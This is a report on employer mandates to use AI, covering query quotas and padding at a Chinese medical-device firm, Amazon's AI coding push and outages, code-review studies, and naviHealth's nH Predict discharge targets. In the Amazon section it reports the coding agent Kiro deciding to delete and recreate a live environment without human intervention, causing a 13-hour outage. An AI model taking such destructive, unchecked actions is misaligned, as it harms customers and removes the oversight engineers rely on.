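A usage target can still do some good. An employee who has never opened the tool can't know how many uses she has for it, if any, and the target gives her a reason to find out. But queries made to try out the tool and queries made only to meet the target both raise the count, so someone has to read them to tell which are which.

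### Two hundred queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full text and time of every query that employees sent to an internal AI assistant at a large Chinese medical-device company (called MedTech Corp. in the paper). The company built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and its own documents, customer records and regulatory files. On March 1, 2025, it opened the assistant to roughly 5,000 employees outside production. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had sent it a query.

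On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered the employees to send at least 200 queries each per month. An employee who fell short once would get a formal warning, and one who fell short repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The assistant's screen showed each person's running total.

Many employees tried the assistant for the first time after the order. By the end of April, 46% had tried it, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. Some of them would have tried it anyway, and because the company imposed the order everywhere at once, there is no group without a mandate to compare them with. But about twice as many employees first tried the assistant in April as in March, when it was new, so curiosity alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

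But three months into the order, about 41% of employees had still never sent a query. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people the company warned or fined, so it is hard to say how seriously employees took the threat.

Those who did use the assistant mostly aimed for the target and stopped there. In 12% of the monthly totals above zero, the employee had sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95%, no more than 220. There would be no reason for totals to cluster at 200 if employees had been using the assistant only when it helped them. They also sent many of their queries late in the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few workdays.

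Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries either repeated word for word something the same employee had asked that month or had nothing to do with work. The off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. An AI model sorted the queries by their relevance to each employee's job, and on a sample of 1,000 it agreed closely with the majority view of three human readers.

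The true share of padding could be higher or lower than 31%. The count would miss an employee who changed one word before resending a question, or who asked a sensible question about medical devices and never read the answer. It could also include questions that weren't padding, since people ask chatbots personal questions even without a quota and may repeat a question in the hope of a better reply. But the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline, which suggests that many were sent to fill the quota.

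### What disappeared when the company halved the target

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time. In July 2025, headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at what employees were typing. It announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches took the new number as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

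The muddle let the researchers compare employees of the same company who were using the same tool in the same month under different targets. They used a difference-in-differences design, like Albright's in Kentucky, with the branches whose target was still 200 as the comparison group. A holiday that reduced everyone's queries would therefore not distort the comparison.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target |
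|---|---|
| All queries | down 28.7 (30% of the average) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | down 26.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | down 2.7 (could easily be chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | up 7% |

The average fell by much less than 100 because many employees had not been sending 200 queries to begin with. In 46% of the monthly records, which include March, the employee sent none.

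About 90% of the fall came from repeated or off-task queries, roughly as expected from the example of the salesperson with 60 good uses. The most specific queries, which name a product and a particular customer, set of data or constraint, increased by 11.5 a month. If the higher target had been sustaining useful habits that were still forming, relaxing it should have reduced work-related queries too.

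The estimate for work-related queries is too imprecise to rule out a fall, since the plausible range runs from 14 fewer a month to 7 more. When the researchers let each branch follow its own trend over time, the estimated fall in work-related queries grew to 8.7 a month. Repeated and off-task queries then made up about 73% of the total decline.

The average also combines two groups whose work-related use changed in opposite directions. Employees who had made close to 200 queries in at least one month cut about 39 repeated or off-task queries and about 20 that appeared work-related. Those 20 may have been padding that mentioned medical devices, or the company may have lost some real use. Everyone else cut about 13 repeated or off-task queries and added about 14 work-related ones. It seems odd that a lower target would lead anyone to do more, but some people may have considered 200 out of reach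 and thought 100 was worth attempting. First-time use also rose briefly in branches that had just switched.

Even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the order padded their totals. When the target fell, they made about 38 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month.

Some employees continued to game the new target. Of active users' monthly totals, 11% were exactly 100, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task. But more people were now using the assistant beyond what the company required. A quarter of the totals were above 110, whereas only 5% had been above 220 under the old rule.

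The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed in a branch when it switched. The researchers found no sign that branches that switched had been following a different trend beforehand, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. But they could not rule out that a local personnel office that was quick to relax the AI quota also relaxed other burdens in the same month. If so, the estimated effect of the quota would include the effects of both changes.

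### Why did sales rise?

The 7% gain is the study's most striking result and the hardest to explain. The estimate is based on just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, with a plausible range of about 1% to 14%. Leaving out any one branch barely changes it, so the gain is not due to a single unusual branch.

Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant for better purposes, or avoided a month-end rush of queries that had crowded out their regular work, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The time saved looks too small to be the full explanation. The salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which at two minutes each comes to one hour, while 7% of a full-time month is about 12 hours.

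The study's correlations raise the same difficulty. Each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer would correspond to a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the measured 7% rise. Perhaps the end-of-month rush did unusual damage, or the quota annoyed people in ways that query counts don't capture. The 7% figure may also be too high, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

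*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier account of the same company by three of the researchers, reported that employees with high query totals tended to sell less. In the later study, the link between total queries and sales is too weak to distinguish from zero, and a relationship appears only when the queries are split by type. Salespeople sold more in months when they sent more work-related queries, and less in months when they sent more repeated or off-task ones. A manager who could see only the totals, which is what most usage dashboards would show, would have learned almost nothing about who was using the assistant well.

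This evidence does not show whether the company should have issued the order. The branch comparison measures only the effect of lowering an existing target. Without any target, voluntary use might have stayed near 15%.

The study also measures queries and sales, not decisions, so it has no data on how often the assistant's answers were wrong or how often employees acted on them. A padded query probably misleads nobody, because the person who sent it never wanted the answer. The greater risk may come from employees who started using the assistant in earnest because of the order. If the assistant gave one of them the wrong specification for a heart valve and she repeated it to a hospital, the logs would still record a high-quality, work-related query.

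### Compulsory use that staff could not fake

Another Chinese company, which sold online lessons, tried a mandate that gave staff no way to pad their usage. The company had an algorithm for choosing the teacher for a prospective pupil's trial class. Sales staff used it for only about 20% of pupils, and tended to pick those least likely to buy, which could make the algorithm look worse than it was.

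Cao, Hu and colleagues report in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption* that the company divided 171 sales workers into three groups for three weeks in 2019. One group could book teachers only through the algorithm, another could book only by hand, and the third could do either. The company enforced this by changing the booking screen. Workers in the algorithm group no longer saw a list of teachers to choose from, so they could not use the algorithm without following its choice.

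Workers who had been forced to use the algorithm used it more in the month after the experiment, when they could choose again. The effect was 15.8 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 21%. Being forced to use it did not seem to make workers leave. In the algorithm group, 48 of 59 workers were still there at the end of the experiment, compared with 47 of 59 in the group with a free choice.

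The researchers attribute this to workers learning that the algorithm was better than they had thought. Those whose conversion rate (the share of trial bookings that led to a purchase) improved most during the three weeks later used the algorithm most, and began using it for more promising pupils. Cao told CUHK Business School that habit alone would have affected everyone in much the same way.

Some workers who had to use the algorithm may have wrongly credited it for an increase in their sales. Their conversion rates rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but rates rose by the same amount among workers who were free to choose.

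This experiment comes closer than the query study to testing whether a mandate changes the quality of decisions. The conversion rate differed by about 0.3 percentage points between forced use and free choice, which is well within the range of chance. Making staff follow the algorithm on every booking therefore had no detectable effect on sales, though it saved them effort. The algorithm was about as good at choosing teachers as the staff were. Requiring staff to follow a worse algorithm would presumably have reduced sales.

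Cao warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressured without understanding why, and she advises companies to show staff the results. Results are easier to show in sales than in most of the work this report covers. The company counted a purchase only if it came within 17 days of the booking, so a worker could soon see which of her bookings had led to purchases. A judge who jails a harmless defendant gets no such feedback, so three weeks of compulsory use would teach her very little about whether to trust the tool.

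## Did pressure to code with AI make software less reliable?

Amazon pressed its engineers to use AI and then had several outages. AI tools played a part in at least two of them, but no public evidence shows that the pressure caused any, and reporters and the company disagree about how far the pressure and the outages are connected. Software should be one of the easier places to learn whether pressure to use AI leads to worse decisions, because bad code can stop customers from paying within minutes, whereas nobody may ever learn that a judge jailed a harmless defendant. But a company can count its outages far more easily than it can work out why an engineer made a particular change.

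### Amazon's target and its own tool

By May 2025, Amazon engineers were describing higher expectations and shorter deadlines as managers pushed them to use AI assistants. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, reports that some teams had lost half of their dozen or so developers but still had to produce as much code. One engineer said that a website feature that used to take a few weeks often had to be ready in a few days. The pressure to use AI coincided with smaller teams and faster releases, either of which could make software fail more often even without AI.

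In July, Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that can edit code and run commands on its own. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to code with AI once a week and tracked it closely, according to Sherwood News' *Amazon’s AI bots have been behind multiple AWS outages*. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers by subscription, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes the company as pushing its own staff to use it. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that Amazon told engineers in a November internal memo that it would keep supporting the AI tools they already used but did not plan to support more from other companies. Engineers kept asking for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon eventually gave in, according to Tangermann, in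 *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

The 80% target was a mild usage mandate. An engineer could meet it by asking for one snippet of code a week and throwing it away, and it did not require anyone to let an agent change a live system.

### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, whose account GeekWire relays, that engineers had allowed the AI coding agent Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages that followed "small but entirely foreseeable".

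In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before it acts, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

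The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the changes, and it is surely right that the permissions mattered, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer who had to order the deletion personally might have hesitated. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. That looks like an admission that one engineer and one agent should not have been able to delete the environment unchecked.

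None of these accounts establishes why the engineers used Kiro. They may have felt watched, or they may have found it quicker. Cloud services also fail for other reasons. A bigger AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Fortnite, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget.

The Financial Times also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

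### The retail site failures of March 2026

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's retail site began showing wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, the site and app failed for almost six hours, and Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders. NDTV takes the order figures from a Business Insider report on internal documents. According to the documents, the March 2 failure was partly due to Q, an AI assistant made by Amazon, and the larger March 5 failure was due to a change that someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. No AI tool was named as a cause of the March 5 failure.

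Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, devoted his weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one bad change broke many other things. The note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" as another feature of the trend, and its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

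The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the documents, reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also cites CNBC's reporting on the same documents, in which Treadwell promised to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake, and we can't tell which from the two versions alone.

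Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error do more damage than it should have.

This description is strained, because the engineer acted on the AI tool's wrong output. That output remains part of the explanation even if the wiki was out of date and better safeguards would have contained the damage. An engineer who had read the old page directly could have made the same mistake, but the label matters because Amazon also says it has seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has not provided data that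 would let anyone else check. If Amazon records errors like this one as user errors, its count of AI-related incidents could miss them.

Amazon has not said whether the engineer doubted the advice or had time to check it. If the engineer simply believed the tool, that would be automation bias, which can occur without pressure from an employer. By contrast, Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, complied with an alert she believed was false.

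### Did Amazon introduce senior sign-off?

The Financial Times reported that, under Treadwell's note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that they do not need this approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

Amazon did tighten its rules, according to the internal documents, which describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. During the reset, engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal tool and pass automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower version of Amazon's denial, that senior sign-off is not required on "every AI-assisted change". The reset and the denial can both be accurate if the new rules covered every change to those systems, whether a person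 or AI wrote it. Or Treadwell may have planned a rule specifically for AI that Amazon then dropped or never enforced.

Treadwell listed several causes besides AI, including weak safeguards in the systems that control other systems, corrupted data, and engineers bypassing authorization requirements, according to Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units dealing with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. The company laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January.

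Treadwell traced the trend to the third quarter of 2025, which began around the time Kiro launched and ended before the October layoffs. Those layoffs can't have started the trend, though they may have made it worse. But some teams were already smaller and working faster by that May, so the timing doesn't establish that AI started it either.

### From the leaderboard to "a finding, not a failing"

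Amazon's staff also had an unofficial reason to use AI. An employee had built a leaderboard called KiroRank, which scored people on their activity on Kiro, and some staff had agents do pointless tasks to climb it. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had told employees that their usage would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Fortune.

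Amazon shut down KiroRank on May 29, 2026, and told Fortune that it was a beta version that only some employees had used. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Treadwell told staff, as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon's employees inflated their AI use much as workers did at the Chinese company that required 200 queries a month, though without the threat of a fine. The pointless tasks wasted computing power, but nobody has linked them to an outage.

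In October 2026, Amazon published new guidance for its engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a memo that describes measures such as token counts and lines of code as "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Under the guidance, an engineer whose work does not benefit from AI has "a finding, not a failing" (quoted in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov, 2026) and should document the reasons and take them to a manager. This makes it easier to admit that a tool doesn't help, but the engineer still has to write an explanation. A colleague who uses the tool for everything doesn't have to write one unless the usage is extreme enough to attract attention.

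The memo keeps the measures. It asks managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI use are not using it effectively, and to check that heavy use at the 90th percentile is producing matching results. It also warns that teams and individuals who neither adopt AI nor increase their output are "falling behind". Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo does not say whether the numbers count in formal reviews, and that Amazon has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. An engineer could reasonably conclude that avoiding AI is still risky.

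Amazon justifies keeping the measures by saying they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That correlation may be real, but it could arise because the most productive teams are also the most eager to try new tools. A team can also deliver more software while causing more failures.

### Does AI-written code have more defects?

Most research on coding with AI measures speed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes two of the best-known trials. One, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, found an average productivity gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers. The other, run by the research organisation METR with AI tools from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI on their own projects, although they believed it had sped them up. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these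 older results are now mainly of historical interest. Neither figure measures defects, but METR's result is a reason not to rely on developers' own impressions of how much AI has helped.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that reported effects on productivity are often positive but depend on how researchers measure them. It concludes that the literature gives no single stable answer.

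*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. That study found that the projects gained speed in the short term but ended up with more complex code. Complex code is harder for the next person to understand, so problems may only appear when somebody has to change it.

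Open-source developers mostly choose their own tools. If their code became more complex after they adopted AI, a similar increase at a company after a mandate could be due to AI use alone rather than the mandate. However, a controlled experiment found no penalty when new developers had to build on code that others had written with AI help.

The choice of tool may matter as much as the choice to use AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and humans opened the other 4,027 in the same projects over the same period. The researchers followed each merged change for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans. An employer that restricts its engineers to one agent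 is therefore making a decision about quality, and the engineers may have good reasons to ask for another.

### A company that ordered twice the output

The most detailed evidence on a coding mandate comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers and other research staff to adopt AI and double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He and colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes much stronger coding models than the models used in the early trials.

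Very little changed when the order went out, but the company reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. That difference-in-differences estimate excludes changes that affected everyone at once.

Unlike the staff who padded their queries, these developers do not seem to have faked much of their gain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting changes into smaller ones would have made it shrink. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests are probably harder to pad than queries because a colleague usually has to read and approve them, a check that the mandate strained.

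| Measure | Before the mandate | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers with twice the work and the same working hours have less time for each change, though they can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

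Because the company was also handling more pull requests, the number that got no human review grew faster than the percentage. For every 100 pull requests the company had once handled, about 11 got no human review. It now handled about 310, and roughly 99 got none. Most of those 99 probably went through an AI reviewer, and researchers are only beginning to evaluate how well such reviewers work.

### Did the thinner review let more bad code through?

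He and colleagues found no sign that pressure to code with AI had caused a sudden drop in software quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

These results are only partly reassuring. A revert happens only if somebody notices the problem and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. The study had no data on outages or customer-reported defects, and two weeks was too short to reveal code that is merely hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones, because they had no records of what each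 fix was for.

A company can have more failures even when a smaller share of its changes fail. Suppose it releases 100 changes a month and 5% of them cause a failure. If it then releases 300 and 4% cause a failure, its customers face 12 failures a month instead of five. At the company in He and colleagues' study, each developer's reverts rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, even though they made up a smaller share of that developer's work.

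*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) advises managers not to treat a falling failure rate as proof that AI has helped. In its computer simulation, agents could increase the number of defects reaching users, even in highly capable teams, because automated repairs sometimes masked a problem. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI coding tools already raise individual output while making whole systems less dependable, with review as the bottleneck. Data from He and colleagues support the claim about review but don't establish that systems have become less dependable.

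### What would separate the mandate from everything else

Amazon, and probably many other companies, introduced an AI usage target at the same time as new tools, shorter deadlines and smaller teams. Each of these changes would show up differently in a company's records.

| Possible cause | What the records should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| AI use | More failures per change when engineers use AI, even in teams with no target |
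| Usage mandate | More failures per change in teams with a target than in teams with the same tools and no target |
| Faster release | More failures in total, but about the same number per change |
| Layoffs | More failures in teams that lost people, including those that use little AI |

Real records would be harder to interpret than this, because shorter deadlines can also make engineers careless, which would raise the failures per change. A mandate may do its harm by speeding everyone up. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) describes a "productivity pressure paradox", in which higher expectations leave developers no time to learn the tools meant to help them meet those expectations. If so, a mandate that includes time for learning could have quite different effects from one with a deadline.

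The cleanest test would be for a company to give every team the same AI tools and set a usage target for a random half of them, while keeping deadlines, staffing and review rules the same. Severe outages are rare, so the company would need to count smaller incidents as well. It would also help to ask engineers, before each risky change, whether they had checked the AI's output and how confident they were in it.

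No study has isolated the effect of requiring developers to use AI. He and colleagues come closest, but they say they do not estimate a separate effect of the mandate. The order reached everyone on the same day, so they cannot distinguish its effect from that of anything else that changed across the company at that time. Their data include 113 developers who never adopted AI, but those developers faced the same target, so comparing them with adopters shows the effect of using AI under a mandate, not the effect of the mandate itself.

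Amazon may be able to run a partial test using its 90-day reset, which imposed extra review on about 335 systems. The company could compare failures in those systems with failures in similar ones just outside the reset. It would have to allow for the tendency of failures to fall after an unusually bad spell, whether or not anyone intervenes. The comparison would measure only the value of extra review, because the pressure to use AI remained in both groups.

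## What happens when disagreeing with the system counts against staff or needs approval?

Amazon's engineers could meet their usage target with one snippet of AI-written code a week, even if they threw it away. Case managers at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, had a target that was harder to fake, because it measured how closely their patients' stays matched the length an algorithm had projected. It therefore rewarded them for following the algorithm, not just for using it.

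Other organisations discourage overrides without setting a target for agreement. Some require a supervisor's approval, and some require a written explanation from staff who reject a recommendation but not from staff who accept it. A target, an approval rule or a form can burden staff even when their override turns out to be right, unlike the penalty in the bail example.

### A target measured in days

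Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Private insurers run an alternative called Medicare Advantage, which must cover the same services. Many of these insurers hire naviHealth to manage care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

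NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients. Former employees told Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the company for the health news site STAT, that after the takeover managers treated this prediction as a discharge date to hit, which made it a recommendation. Several of the former employees thought the algorithm itself was useful and objected only to how the company applied it.

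According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to a whole caseload. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, a 1% margin meant they could stay no more than 101 days between them. For one patient, the margins would be tiny. The algorithm projected 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. One percent of that is about four hours, and 3% is about 12.

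Pooling makes the target more reasonable than the four-hour figure suggests, because a patient who goes home early offsets one who needs longer, but it still leaves little allowance for long extensions. Walter's insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or use the bathroom without help, and a federal judge later ruled that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment. This was in 2019, before the 1% target, and her insurer was a naviHealth client other than UnitedHealth. Under the later target, a three-week extension would have used up the allowance of more than 120 patients like her, unless others left early.

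Bad luck could also put a case manager over the limit. Ross and Herman watched one who had 27 patients, including a man with a broken shoulder whose projection was 17 days. Suppose all 27 had 17-day projections that were right on average, but patients' real needs typically differed by about a week in either direction. If everyone left exactly when ready, the group would exceed its allowance of four and a half days about 45% of the time. Even over a full year, with about 580 patients, the case manager would miss the target more than a quarter of the time. Neither she nor the algorithm would have done anything wrong, but she could protect herself by getting some patients out early.

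The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. If the company counted these in full, a patient readmitted on the third day of a 17-day projection would have freed 14 days for the other patients on the list. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so the change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears.

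Meeting the target would not show that patients had left at the right time. Total stays would be close to the projection if the algorithm were accurate, but also if the company stopped paying on the projected date whether or not patients had recovered.

### What happened to staff who missed it?

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager in Georgia, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed deadlines for filing paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show whether the company would have fired her for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

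NaviHealth replied that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It said supervisors would look into the reasons if case managers missed it, but the company would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. However, one of the documents listed the target among a case manager's own goals for the year, and a presentation tracked how a group of case managers did against it each month. They met it early in 2023 and exceeded it in the summer.

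The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence about discipline is weaker because it comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous and some unhappy with the company. They would know how their own supervisors behaved, but they can't show how often naviHealth disciplined people across a workforce of thousands.

### Is the tool only a guide?

UnitedHealth's main defence is that nH Predict does not decide anything. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson called the tool's projections "estimates only". UnitedHealth Group's February 2026 court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, use the tool to plan patients' discharges and help choose when to review their cases. It says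 that case managers can approve more care but cannot deny it, and that only a physician can issue a denial, using Medicare's criteria and "without relying on nH Predict".

Care coordinators cannot deny care, but they can influence whether a patient loses it. They gather the medical records and decide whether to press for more days or refer the patient to a physician. According to UnitedHealth's filing, the company has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 physicians, or roughly one physician for every 16 coordinators, so the physicians depend heavily on what the coordinators send them. If a target makes a coordinator less willing to argue for an extension, it can affect the outcome even when the physician doesn't know the target exists.

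Some case managers argued and lost. In 2021, staff complained in internal messages that physicians had refused further care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file. In Walter's case, a naviHealth physician cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. Although this happened in 2019, under earlier owners, it is hard to reconcile with the company's 2023 statement that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions.

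A training document directed case managers to respond to nursing-home staff who thought a discharge was unsafe partly by citing the algorithm's comparison with similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question may do that, but it also makes the algorithm's average the starting point and leaves the nurse to prove that the patient is an exception.

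### Why the 90% figure is not an error rate

Potter (2026) traces the often-quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to a lawsuit alleging that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

Suppose the company denied further care to 100,000 patients. By the lawsuit's figures, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the overall share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

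Those 200 patients are also unlikely to be typical. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and people with relatives who can spend days on the phone are better able to. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all, so an unchallenged denial is not necessarily sound.

Appeals are an imperfect check, too. Dolores Millam had a broken leg and a 15-day projection. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her care while staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals, and then a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. A study that stopped at the second appeal would have counted the denial as correct.

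One patient can also account for several reversals. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that when patients won their appeals, her supervisor had her request new medical records immediately, and another denial almost always followed. NaviHealth said that repeated denials can have good reasons, such as when a discharge had been waiting on a wheelchair ramp that has since been installed. Nobody appeals an approval, so we can't learn from appeals how many patients stayed longer than they needed to. Those stays are also errors, since they cost money and expose patients to infections.

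A larger share of people appeal when an insurer refuses to approve care in advance. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If the reversals were correct, at least about 9% of all the denials were wrong. But this figure covers the whole industry and mostly concerns decisions other than when to stop paying for a nursing home.

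### The lawsuit and the Medicare rule

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families sued in November 2023.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims based on the insurance contract survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

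In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this kind of care. These records could show whether case managers were penalized for missing the target. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) did not require the company to reveal the algorithm's code or data. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the families got at least part of what they had asked for in six of seven categories of documents.

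The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. Both changes came at the same time, and naviHealth later changed owners and tightened its targets, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change. A higher denial rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate.

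No court has yet decided whether the families are right. By August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The families have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Even a verdict would not show how often the decisions were wrong, since the surviving claims concern who made them.

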